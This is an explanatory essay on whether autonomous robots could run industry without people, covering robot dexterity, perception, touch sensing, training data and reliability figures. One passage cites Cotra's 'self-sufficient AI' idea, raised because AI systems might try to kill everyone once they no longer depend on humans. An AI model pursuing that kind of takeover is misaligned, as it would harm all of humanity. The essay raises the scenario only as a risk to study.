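# Could Autonomous Robots Run Production and Management Without Humans?

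## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Automation means having machines do work that people would otherwise do. It has gone on for centuries in farming, textiles and metalworking, and more recently in offices, but people have still run and repaired the machines and decided what they should make. Robots that can move around, see and reason might take over those jobs too. Engineers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such robots could do all of a society's physical work, management and research without human help, and about whether people would let them.

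The question is whether machines could keep production and management going if every worker, manager and engineer stopped work on the same day and did not come back. The power stations, farms, mines and factories would still stand, with every robot and computer in them switched on. To do so, the machines would have to repair what breaks and replace what wears out.

That thought experiment contains three questions. Can robots move, perceive and reason as well as people? If they could, would there also be enough robots, spare parts, energy, raw materials, know-how, management and research for industry to run itself? And would people give up control? Answering yes to one doesn't settle the other two. A robot might do everything a human body can do for a week, then have to go back to the factory because a motor in its elbow has worn out. The elbow example comes from *How Long Until AI Doesn’t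 Need Humans?*, a published conversation between Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about robots and self-driving cars. Such a robot has the abilities, but an economy of them might still fail to keep itself in repair. Even sturdier robots that could do every job might stand idle because owners, voters or regulators wanted a person in charge.

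### One pump, three abilities

Replacing a worn pump is ordinary maintenance, and it shows what "move, perceive and reason" covers. StFX's *Pump Change* (2022) is a one-page, 20-step procedure for the heating plant at St. Francis Xavier University in Canada. The worker turns off the power, closes the valves on the suction, discharge and recirculating lines, and locks and tags each one so that nobody turns anything back on. Then the worker drains the oil, undoes the pipe unions on both sides, disconnects the pump from its motor, unbolts it from its foundation, fits the new one, reassembles everything and checks for leaks.

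Motor control is the ability to make the right movements with the right force. Some parts of the pump job take strength, such as using the two pipe wrenches on the tool list, and others take delicacy. In MRO Magazine's *Focus on Pumps* (2001), the manufacturer ITT Industries warns maintenance workers that seals are most often damaged during installation. It advises them to keep dirty hands off the surface, slide the seal along the shaft with soapy water and try not to chip it.

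Perception is the ability to work out the state of the world from sight, touch, sound and other senses. The worker has to tell the suction valve from the discharge valve, notice when the oil has finished draining, feel when a bolt is tight and spot a leak.

Reasoning is the ability to draw conclusions from what one knows and to choose what to do. Step 11 of the university's procedure reads only "Repair or replace pump", but carrying it out can take a lot of reasoning. ITT would have the worker first ask whether the pump can come out of service, since it might supply chilled water to a hospital's operating suite. The motor may also have an emergency power source that needs isolating. Grooves in the old seal may be a sign of particles or chemicals in the water. If so, an identical new seal will wear out the same way, and the worker has to choose a tougher one or find a way to clean the water.

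Many steps need all three abilities at once. To line up the pump's shaft with the motor's, the worker measures how far off they are, works out which metal spacers to put under the motor, places them, tightens the motor down and measures again. A straight edge and taper gauges are accurate enough at 1,750 revolutions per minute, but at 3,500 the worker needs a dial indicator. The worker checks the alignment again once the pump has reached its running temperature.

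A rule above the 20 steps bars anyone from starting the job without training and a supervisor's authorisation. This requirement is separate from these abilities and is a small example of the question of control. Step 11 also depends on someone having made a new pump and the parts to repair an old one.

### Moravec's paradox

The wrench work in the pump job may be harder to automate than the diagnosis. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that programmers could fairly easily get a computer to match an adult at checkers or on an intelligence test, but could hardly get it to match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. This is known as Moravec's paradox. His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have had about a billion years to refine sensing and movement, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Sensing and movement feel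 effortless because they are so highly developed, which also makes them harder for engineers to copy.

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026), a paper that grew out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, gives a reason that does not depend on the evolutionary story. Most of today's AI learns from fixed collections of text, images and video, whereas a robot has to act continuously and in real time. Its sensor readings are noisy and partial, and it has to handle objects it has never met and surfaces of unknown friction. It also cannot reset after a mistake, such as cracking a pipe fitting and flooding a pump room.

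The contrast appears even among physical tasks. Fortune (2025) reported that speakers at a December 2025 conference warned against reading too much into videos of backflipping humanoids (robots of roughly human shape), because many humanoids still struggled with stairs or a glass of water. According to Lee, dancing and other large movements are "just physics", while picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

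Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he says nobody has tested it. A proper test would take a broad sample of tasks and plot how hard each one is for people against how hard it is for machines. But AI researchers take little interest in tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, or that look hopeless for both, like predicting stock prices. Without those tasks, the rest will seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning brought a sudden jump in object recognition around 2012, and people stopped using it as an example. Narayanan argues that robotics could improve just as suddenly, so the paradox gives false comfort to anyone who relies on it to predict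 that manual jobs are safe.

This criticism of the paradox as a forecasting rule seems right. It weakens the argument from Zador and colleagues less, because that argument rests on what physical work demands and doesn't depend on ranking tasks by difficulty. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains may be more useful than the paradox. In a closed domain, such as chess, somebody has specified all the rules. In an open domain, such as law or scientific research, things come up that nobody specified, and often there is no quick way to check an answer. The 20-step pump procedure reads like a closed domain, but the pump room, with its possible second power source and oddly worn seal, is an open one.

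### Scripted arms and autonomous robots

Factories have long got useful work out of robots by limiting the situations the robots have to handle. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the international standards body ISO, defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled manipulator that people can reprogram for different purposes and that moves along at least three axes. A draft revision, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), describes how a person may program one by leading the arm by hand through the positions it needs to reach, or by stepping it through them with a hand-held control unit. The controller stores the result as a task program, which the arm carries out in automatic mode.

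A welding arm that works this way can run for a long time without a person steering it. But it will weld at the same point in space whether or not a car door is there, unless engineers have added sensors that correct its path. People, or other machines that people have set up, make sure the door is there.

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses, decides and acts in the physical world without a person steering it. ISO similarly defines autonomy as the ability to perform tasks "based on current state and sensing, without human intervention". ISO treats autonomy as a matter of degree, and the border with scripted machines is blurred because even an arm that adjusts its grip with a force sensor has a little autonomy. A robot would need a great deal more to change a pump in an unfamiliar plant.

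A robot with legs or a human shape is not necessarily autonomous. A mobile manipulator is a robot that can both move around, on wheels or legs, and handle objects. A person may be controlling it from a distance, which is called teleoperation and which bomb disposal teams rely on. ISO classifies a teleoperated manipulator separately, as a "robotic device", because it lacks some characteristics of a robot. The distinction matters for judging evidence, because a video of a humanoid tidying a kitchen looks the same whether software or a person in the next room is controlling it.

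### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Suppose that autonomous robots have spread through some sector of the economy. To tell whether they could run it, Cotra proposed a test in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, in 2026: take the people away, or the machines, and see how far output falls. Write *Y* for a sector's output with people and machines together, *H* for its output with people alone and *M* for its output with machines alone. Her three thresholds are then:

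| Threshold | What it means | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone produce something | *M* > 0 |
| Parity | Removing the machines hurts output more than removing the people | *M* > *H* |
| Supremacy | Removing the people raises output | *M* > *Y* |

Her main example is farming, with a country's harvest set at 100. If farmers had to give up all their machinery and work like medieval peasants, Cotra reckons, yields would probably fall by well over 90%, so *H* is below 10. If the people left and the machines stayed, the ploughs and combine harvesters would sit idle, so *M* is 0. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines are complements, each making the other more productive.

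By the same arithmetic, parity can be a low bar. Suppose *H* is 8 and driverless machinery could one day bring in a harvest of 15 by itself. Farming would have passed parity, but the country would starve on that harvest. Supremacy is the demanding threshold, and Cotra's example is chess. A person who teams up with a chess program can draw against another program by deferring to their own program on every move, so the person adds nothing except cost.

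According to Cotra, no major sector has reached even adequacy, because removing people would cut output by 100% in every sector, now as in the past. This is partly because people still do the steps that connect the rest of the work, even though machines already do so much of it. Lee notes that a simple, sturdy robot can do 90% of the job for most factory tasks, provided that a person sets the box of parts next to it. Without that person, the robot has nothing to work on and output falls by 100%. Even a lights-out factory, which runs for some period with no workers on site, depends on people elsewhere to supply and repair it.

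Productivity figures do not measure adequacy either. A tractor that lets one farmer work ten times as much land raises output per farmer tenfold but leaves *M* at zero. Robots could raise output in every industry for decades without bringing any industry closer to running without humans.

Cotra's claim is a judgement, since nobody has tested it by removing all the people from a sector. It is hard to dispute for farming. She is less sure about AI research. She expects that AI agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, but she would not be greatly surprised to learn that they had already reached adequacy. Machines could reach adequacy in a field without anyone noticing, because nobody would hand the field over to machines that could barely run it. The definition also does not specify how long the machines must keep going. A hydroelectric dam might generate power for some time after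 its staff left, and whether that counts depends on the period required. For a society without workers, the period has to be long enough for equipment to wear out.

### Self-sufficiency and a weaker version of it

Another of Cotra's definitions centres on wear. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), published in Planned Obsolescence, asks what it would take for AI systems to outlast humanity. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems and their physical infrastructure such that, if every human suddenly died, the AIs could go on copying themselves until they reached physical limits. That infrastructure consists of the chips the AIs run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry.

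To stay switched on, the machines would have to repair and eventually replace their power supply and the buildings that house their chips. They could start copying themselves by making their software more efficient, so that more AIs fit on the same hardware. Further copies would require more hardware, so robots would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up buildings and power stations for them. Over the long term, the machines would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms, all of which would require new science.

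The ability to do the work would not be enough to meet the definition. Cotra imagines AI that could handle every part of this industry while people still built and maintained the power plants. If everyone died at that point, the AI might struggle to build the robots it needed before the grid failed. She considers it an advantage that the definition depends on what people have actually handed over, because she expects companies to automate as soon as they can. She also expects an ambiguous period in which a few people still do odd tasks and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

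Cotra is interested in the idea because of the risk that AI systems might try to kill everyone, which would be self-defeating if they were not yet self-sufficient. In a society where people were alive but no longer worked, the machines would not need to multiply, but they would have to feed, house and heat the population as well as maintain themselves.

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when self-sufficiency might arrive, but they agree that a weaker version would come first. In it, an AI supplies the expertise and makes the decisions, and people with no special training wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions. This removes most of the need for robotic motor control, but the AI still needs just as much reasoning and knowledge. Lee doubts that an AI could learn everything that semiconductor workers know, because much of it is tacit, meaning that workers have it but nobody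 has written it down. Cotra replies that companies would profit from training AI on this know-how, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

Cotra and Lee also differ on how many people it would take. Cotra suggested a thousand, alongside millions of robots. Lee guessed tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered around the world, in places like telephone poles and crawl spaces, and if a mine in Chile needs a person for 1% of its work, that person has to be in Chile. Lee also hopes that people would refuse to live like that, which is again a question of control.

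### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has taken all the people out of a major sector, so the evidence is indirect. Laboratory trials of movement, touch, perception and reasoning provide evidence of what robots are able to do. They yield a success rate, which is the share of attempts at a task that a robot completes. A rate measured in one kitchen or at one workbench may not hold in another, or after a thousand hours of use. Records from factories, warehouses and roads cover real work over longer periods, but with people nearby to step in. These records can show how often a machine needs help, but not what would happen if help never came.

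For the rest of industry, engineers have estimated the robots, parts and people that an automated economy would need, but their estimates are only as good as their assumptions. Economists assume in their models that machines can replace labour, and work out what would follow. Trials of AI as a manager or a researcher test work that involves little physical labour, on a far smaller scale than an economy. The evidence on control comes from surveys, experiments and what people have already delegated, and all of it concerns machines less capable than the ones in the question.

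## Trials of robot movement, hands and touch

To change a pump, a robot has to get to the pump room and then do precise and sometimes forceful work with its hands. Robots have improved quickly at both since engineers began training neural networks to produce the movements instead of writing rules for them. Robots now learn to walk mostly by practicing in simulation, and to use their hands mostly by copying people.

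### Learning to walk in simulation

In reinforcement learning, a program tries something, gets a score and adjusts itself to score higher next time. A robot learning to walk this way falls constantly at first, so engineers train the program on simulated robots to avoid damaging real ones.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes how the humanoid robot company trained the network that keeps its robot balanced. Figure scored the network on how closely it followed more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, rather than writing separate scoring rules for walking, turning and crouching. It ran more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied the physical conditions among them, so that a real floor would resemble conditions from training. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code and has 10 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), a tiny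 number compared with a chatbot's. A thousand times a second, it receives the state of every joint and sends a command to every motor.

Walking suits this approach because small errors rarely matter. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. Skills learned in simulation also carry over to the real world more reliably for getting around than for handling things.

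### From camera image to joint command

For hand work, many leading companies use a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in words into robot movements. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) explain in *π\*0.6* how they built one at Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for many kinds of robot. Their test robot has two arms on a fixed stand, each ending in a two-fingered gripper that can only open and close. It has one camera between the arms and one on each wrist.

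When someone asks this robot for an espresso, the model takes in the latest three images, the joint and gripper positions, and the request. Its largest part, a 4-billion-parameter network of the kind that can answer questions about pictures, writes out the next small step in words, such as "pick up the coffee cup". A smaller network, the action expert, turns the inputs and this step into an action chunk, a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands, 50 for every second of movement. The arms carry out the chunk, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats.

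The action expert produces a chunk using a method called flow matching. In training, engineers blend a recorded movement *a* with random noise *ω* to get *ηa* + (1 − *η*)*ω*, where *η* is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference *ω* − *a* from the blend. In use, it starts from pure noise and subtracts a little of the predicted difference at a time until a movement is left. Flow matching works well for tasks with several good solutions, whereas a network that averaged two ways of picking up a cup might send the robot's hand to the empty space between them.

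The recorded movements come mainly from teleoperation. Amin and colleagues trained their model first on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and many kinds of robot, and then on demonstrations of the particular job.

Figure's Helix 02 splits robot control among three layers. A slow one interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and a third, which keeps the robot balanced, carries them out. In Figure's main demonstration, a humanoid spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher in a full-sized kitchen, performing 61 actions in the right order with nobody steering it. With its hands full, it shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. Figure gave no success rate, so outsiders don't know how many attempts the video took.

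### Getting better with practice

A robot that only copies people can at best match its demonstrations. Its small errors also build up, because each one leaves it in a position slightly different from any it trained on.

Amin and colleagues therefore have the robot practise. It attempts a task hundreds of times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. Sometimes an expert takes over by teleoperation to correct a mistake. From these records another network learns to look at a scene and estimate how many steps remain before the task is done. Each stretch of movement then gets a score, its advantage:

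*A* = (steps remaining before) − (steps remaining after) − (steps taken)

If the estimate falls from 400 to 300 while the robot takes 50 steps, the advantage is +50, which means the robot is doing better than expected. If instead it fumbles the cup and the estimate rises to 420, the advantage is −70. The team retrains the model on all the data, good and bad, with each stretch labeled positive or negative. In use, the label is always set to positive, so the model produces the kind of movement that went well.

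The scores help to find the real cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that can't insert an espresso machine's filter holder because it had grasped the holder badly when picking it up.

After practice, the robot succeeded at least about 90% of the time at folding T-shirts and shorts, assembling boxes and making a double espresso, and it made espresso for 13 hours straight. Its success rate with button-up shirts stayed below 90%. On the hardest tasks, practice roughly halved failures and more than doubled successes per hour. People still had to judge the attempts, make corrections and reset the scene each time. For delicate steps, such as lining up a screwdriver with a tiny screw, Physical Intelligence has since described a method that needs only minutes or hours of practice on the real robot.

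### Cables, furniture and keys

Rivière and Denain placed each task in one of five grades, based on what the best robots of any shape could do in early 2026. At the lowest grade, "early research stage", robots have shown only fragments of the task. At "significant limits in lab", they have shown individual skills under severe constraints. At "validated in lab", they can do most of the task fairly reliably in a controlled setting. "Pilot deployment" means real use in a limited area or role, and "production deployment" means commercial use that covers its costs.

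The cable task is to connect three kinds of cable inside a desktop computer's case so that the computer starts. No robot had tried it. One robot had plugged in four types of connector with 100% success, but it took 27 seconds for each, the plugs were rigid and the ports were easy to reach. The battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability at human speed for humanoids that plug in connectors on floppy cables, which are much harder to handle than rigid plugs, but those ports are also easy to reach. Inside a computer case, a robot would have to fit its hand into a cramped space and work with its view partly blocked. Rivière and Denain gave the task the second-lowest grade.

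Flat-pack furniture assembly ranked lowest. The robot has to build a piece it never trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. In the closest attempt, a Berkeley robot held planks in position while a person drove in all the screws. The robot could handle only one kind of plank, and the last plank had special handles.

Inserting small objects, such as keys, also got the second-lowest grade. A Physical Intelligence robot took about five times as long as a person to unlock a lockbox and a door. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, so it had probably trained on those same locks. ByteDance's robot threaded shoelaces through eyelets 83% of the time, also at about a fifth of human speed. Google DeepMind's robot laced a shoe in 70% of attempts at an easy version of the task and 40% at a messy one. None of these robots showed transfer (doing the task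 with objects, places or robot bodies absent from training), which limits their commercial use.

Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't regard this as the main obstacle, since a robot can work 20 hours a day.

Some of these numbers soon looked old. In April 2026 the robotics company Generalist released a model called GEN-1, which it compared on three jobs with its own model from five months before and with a network that had no general training at all:

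| Task | No general training | Previous model | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

Generalist's GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data for each task and folded a box in 12 seconds, against about 34 for earlier models. The company says that GEN-1 fell short of a 99% success rate on some tasks, and that some uses would need a higher rate than that. It also says that the next version, GEN-1.5, can learn a new task from as little as 12 seconds of demonstration. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the model got a new robot to fold laundry without any laundry data for that robot.

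### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that humanoids trained in the current way will never be as good with their hands as people. Brooks is an MIT roboticist who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. He now helps run a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so he has a commercial stake in the question.

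The companies Brooks criticises argue that learning from huge amounts of data solved speech recognition, image labelling and language, so enough recordings of hands at work should solve dexterity. Brooks replies that in all three cases people had first put the data into a suitable form. Speech systems receive sound split into frequency bands, a technique that grew out of telephone engineering. Image systems use a network structure inspired by cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. Language models receive text cut into fragments of words, and writing is itself an old technology for storing language. People have never had a way to record touch, transmit it and play it back, so nobody knows what the equivalent preparation would be.

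He then argues that dexterity depends on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. In a video from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she drops matches, fumbles and takes four times as long. Video of a skilled hand contains no information about touch. Figure had just announced that it would train robots on first-person video, and Tesla had its workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras. Brooks expected it to take more than ten years for anyone to profit from humanoids with even minimal dexterity.

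### Replies from cameras and from fingertips

His colleague Benjie Holson had just published 15 challenges for humanoids, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. Holson chose several because he thought they would need force sensing or better hands, and he expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of the 15, Holson told Scientific American in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Its robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors.

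They seem to have managed this visually. A wrist camera can show the rubber fingers squashing when they grip, or the knife flexing and the bread sinking under it, and the model can learn to estimate force from that. This is strong evidence against Brooks's claim that the approach cannot learn such tasks. But Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports an average success rate of only 52%, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot could peel an orange only with a tool, which was against Holson's rules.

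Readers of Brooks's essay raised other objections in the comments. One pointed to a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and has a job. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires, and that without touch nobody can reach into a bag, recognise what is there and pull out the right thing. Another reader suggested infrared, ultrasound and other sensors as substitutes for touch. Brooks did not object, because he was criticising training on ordinary video alone.

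Zaki Hussein, whose company Touchlab develops robotic touch, notes in Smith's *Handle with care* that a robot's hand blocks the wrist camera's view as it closes on an object. A loosening bottle cap and a finger slipping around the rim can look the same to the camera.

Robots with touch now do better on this sort of task. TechNode's *Ant Group’s Robbyant open-sources tactile AI model for robot hands* (2026) reports that Robbyant, the robotics unit of the Chinese company Ant Group, released LingBot-Touch, a model that interprets signals from touch sensors, in November 2026. Robbyant tried it with four control models in 26 tests on real robot hands, including turning pages and telling mahjong tiles apart. The Chinese news report *蚂蚁灵波 LingBot-Touch 触觉基础模型开源*, from IT之家, says average success rates were 14 to 26 percentage points higher than those of the same models without touch.

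The bottle-cap test is the most interesting for Brooks's argument. Without touch, the robot unscrewed the cap 56.25% of the time. With raw sensor signals the rate was 62.5%, and when LingBot-Touch first turned those signals into positions and forces on the fingertip, it was 90%. The two lower rates match nine and ten successes out of 16, so they may differ by a single attempt. Brooks had said that touch would need this sort of preparation, but he was too pessimistic about how soon somebody would build it.

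Figure, one of the two companies he singled out, has also put touch sensors in its robot's fingertips. They detect forces as small as three grams, and Figure's videos show the hand picking a single pill out of a box and pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe. A robot has also struck a match, as in Brooks's example. ROBOTERA (2026), which makes five-fingered hands, describes a November 2026 demonstration in which a robot running NVIDIA's GR00T 2 model struck a match, lit a lamp and dropped the match into water. It succeeded 75% of the time. NVIDIA's researchers had trained the model on data from people wearing an exoskeleton that recorded the force at their fingertips.

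Brooks's complaint about hardware has held up better. He wrote that nobody had made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work, which is why most robots still use two-fingered grippers or suction cups. A 21-joint hand that Tianji Intelligence (2026) exhibited in November can press with 10 newtons per fingertip, about the weight of a litre of water. The company rates it for a million grasps without a load. At one grasp every five seconds for 20 hours a day, it would reach that number in 69 days.

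### When a large robot falls

Brooks also advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from any full-size humanoid that is walking. Today's humanoids use energy to stay upright, and when one starts to tip, powerful motors throw out a leg. If the leg catches the robot, it pushes against the ground and the energy drains away within a few hundred milliseconds. If it doesn't, the fast-moving metal leg hits whatever is in the way.

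A full-size humanoid can do more harm than a half-size one because weight grows with the cube of height. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs 2³ = 8 times as much, so its limbs carry eight times the energy at the same speed. It also falls from twice the height, which makes the energy of the fall 16 times greater.

Holson agrees about the danger and prefers what he calls centaur robots, which have arms and a head on a wheeled base and stay upright if the power fails. A commenter who appeared to work for Agility Robotics, which makes a humanoid called Digit, replied that factories already keep most industrial robots away from people and can do the same with humanoids. The commenter thought two years was a conservative estimate for a robot safe enough to work among people. Brooks, who was once too close to a Digit when it fell, was not convinced.

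Falls matter less in a plant with no workers, since nobody would get hurt, but a falling robot could still wreck itself or the pipework.

### The shortage of training data

Language models had the web to learn from, but nobody had recorded hands at work on anything like that scale. Physical Intelligence points out that people don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a pan, because everyone can do it without being able to explain how. Teleoperation fills the gap slowly, since every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour on a robot.

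Generalist left robots out of the early stage of training. It collected data through thousands of low-cost devices that people wear while they work in homes, warehouses and factories. *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reported 270,000 hours of data in November 2025, with 10,000 more added each week. By April 2026 the total had passed half a million hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Only the last hour or so of training on a task uses a robot.

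Generalist declared that data no longer limited robotics. Its own measurements leave room for doubt. It found that a model's error in predicting the next movement follows a power law,

*L*(*D*) = (*D*c / *D*)^*α*

where *D* is the amount of general training data and *D*c and *α* are constants for the task. More data always helps, but each halving of the error takes the same multiple of data as the one before. If *α* were 0.3, for instance, that multiple would be about ten. Holson gives the same rule of thumb from experience: each step towards handling new tables, lighting and socks seems to take ten times as much data. The best success rates in Generalist's tests also needed more than 550 hours of data on the particular jobs, on top of the general training.

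Ordinary video of people costs even less to collect, and Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that models get better at learning from it as they grow, but it doesn't record force. Simulation can supply almost unlimited practice. Smith recalls OpenAI's robot hand, which solved a Rubik's Cube in 2019 after about 13,000 years of simulated practice. That is a lot of practice for one task, though, and soft or slippery objects are hard to simulate well.

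Robots already at work could gather training data. Amin and colleagues did this on a small scale with robots that assembled boxes for a factory, using 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections in each round of training. A large fleet would produce far more data, but customers will take a large fleet only once the robots are good enough to be worth having.

Touch remains the scarcest kind of data. Robbyant trained LingBot-Touch on nearly 5,000 hours of touch data, about a hundredth the size of Generalist's collection. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues assembled 100 hours for the control model that later unscrewed the bottle caps.

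### One task and a working day

A robot that succeeds 99% of the time may still need frequent human help. If it folds a box every 12 seconds, it gets through 300 an hour and spoils three of them, or 24 in an eight-hour shift. This hardly matters if the robot can throw the bad box away and start again, but if it jams, a person has to step in.

Long unbroken runs are some evidence that a robot usually doesn't jam. Generalist's robot folded more than 200 boxes in a row without an intervention, meaning that nobody had to correct it, reset it or take over. If its success rate were exactly 99% per box, the chance of 200 straight successes would be only about 13%. So the true rate was probably higher, or the robot recovered from some failures by itself, or the company picked a good run to publish. The best run that Rivière and Denain describe lasted 24 hours, in which a robot from DYNA Robotics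 folded more than 850 napkins with a 99.4% success rate and no interventions. That is about five failures in a day, but the robot did only this one task.

Robots are more likely to fail at jobs with many steps. If a robot had a 99% chance of getting each of the 20 steps of the pump procedure right, and could not recover from a mistake, it would finish the job 82% of the time. At 95% a step, it would finish 36% of the time. The ability to recover from mistakes therefore matters at least as much as precision, but short videos seldom show whether a robot has it.

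The choice of task also makes the results look better. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index put the failure rate for household tasks at roughly 88% in the same month that Generalist announced its 99%. Independent testing is scarce because it needs real robots and people to reset them. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that signed up as judges for RoboArena, a public ranking in which volunteers compare pairs of robot models, often left their assigned evaluations unfinished.

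Even a genuine 99% success rate on every task would leave much of a maintenance worker's job untested. In the trials, people chose the robot's task and put the right objects in front of it beforehand. A maintenance worker has to walk to the job, and may find a seized bolt, go back for another tool, and be called away to a blocked drain before the pump is running again.

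## Trials of robot perception and reasoning in unfamiliar places

To deal with a seized bolt in an unfamiliar pump room, a robot has to recognise the bolt, look from several angles, compare what it sees now with what it saw earlier, and keep track of things it can't currently see. A single camera picture won't show whether there is a second bolt on the far side of the pump, whether someone has moved the spare seal since the robot put it down, whether the wrench turned the bolt or slipped round its head, or whether a technician has knelt down behind the robot.

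The robot then has to reason about what it has seen. It must drain the oil before it disconnects the pipe unions, so the order of steps matters. It has to remember which valves it closed and notice when an approach isn't working. It also has to recognise when more force will break something and it should ask for help.

According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), transfer, which the company calls generalisation, is a bigger challenge in robotics than agility or dexterity. In February 2026, Rivière and Denain similarly called transfer the main bottleneck and advised readers not to assume it unless a company explicitly shows it. Among household tasks, they found good evidence of it only for laundry and tidying. Even there, robots had not shown that they could handle an appliance with unfamiliar controls or things in an unexpected state, such as a nearly full dishwasher.

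### A slow planner and a fast controller

Large neural networks are good at working out what is happening in a scene, but they are slow. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of chat models controlling robots, estimates that a legged robot needs about 83 commands a second to keep its balance. A chat model that answers without reasoning first gives one only every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the robot falls before the next command arrives.

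Engineers can run two networks at different speeds, as in Figure's layered system. Figure's *Helix* describes a slow network that sends a fast one a set of numbers representing what the robot should be doing. If the robot is passing something to another robot whose arm drifts, the fast network adjusts immediately while the slow one maintains the goal.

Physical Intelligence uses a similar division in π0.7, the model it released in April 2026. On most of its robots, the fast network plans one second of movement, the arms carry out the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, and the network plans again. Meanwhile, separate processes work out the next instruction, and the fast network uses the latest one it has received. The engineers also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds in training so that the arms would move smoothly despite computing delays.

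In this arrangement, the planner's information is always a little out of date, so if someone takes the cup away, the controller may keep working for a few seconds toward a goal that no longer makes sense. This delay matters little when the robot is folding towels, but it could be dangerous when a person's hand is near a live pump.

### Remembering what has happened

Many robot models act only on what the cameras show at that moment, so a robot using one to make coffee could not track how many scoops it had already put in the filter. π0.7 also receives up to six earlier frames from each camera, taken one second apart. It compresses them to take up no more room in the network than a single picture, so the extra memory doesn't slow the robot down.

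A robot can't tell from six seconds of images whether it closed a valve ten minutes ago. For longer tasks, its planner can work from a list of the instructions it has already given, which takes up far less room than video. If the planner gives a new instruction every ten seconds, a ten-minute job produces 60 short lines. However, the list records what the robot set out to do, which may differ from what happened. Unless the robot checked, "Close the valve" will be on the list even if the handle jammed halfway.

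Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 on four tasks that need memory: swapping three mugs, finding an object, scooping coffee and cleaning a window. It did as well as or better than models trained specially for those tasks. There is less evidence that robots can do long jobs in unfamiliar places. The longest unfamiliar kitchen tasks in the same tests took up to about five minutes, and Figure's dishwasher demonstration took four. The robot that folded napkins for 24 hours doesn't show that robots can remember what they have done over a long job, because it didn't need to remember earlier napkins to fold the next one.

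### Telling a robot how to do something

π0.7 receives camera images, joint positions and the next step in words. It also receives labels for how fast to do the job, how well to do it on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether to make a mistake.

Labeling recordings for quality and mistakes lets Physical Intelligence train on failures and clumsy attempts without teaching the robot to copy them. These labels are more detailed than the positive and negative ones that Amin and colleagues used for practice. When the robot is in use, the quality is always set to 5 and the mistake label to "false". To test the labels, Physical Intelligence sorted its laundry recordings by quality and trained models with and without labels on the best 30%, 50% and 80%, and on all of them. With the labels, the robot kept improving as worse recordings were added, but without them the extra data could make it worse.

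The most unusual input is a picture of what the cameras should see once the next step is done. A separate network, which began as a general image generator, draws it from the current scene and that step. The instruction "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle, but the picture can show the gripper around it. The controller then only has to work out which movements lead from the current view to the one in the picture. The network draws a new picture when the step changes or after four seconds.

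These pictures supply knowledge that robot recordings lack. Asked to "pick up the spoon", π0.7 and its predecessors all did well. Asked for the object one would use to eat soup, or for the fruit on the largest plate, the older models did much worse, and the pictures improved π0.7's results further. In another test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although every recording of the task showed the reverse. It needed the pictures to succeed, and without them it tended to repeat the recorded direction. That would be dangerous for a robot that has to reopen a valve it has only ever closed.

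### A shirt, an air fryer and an unfamiliar arm

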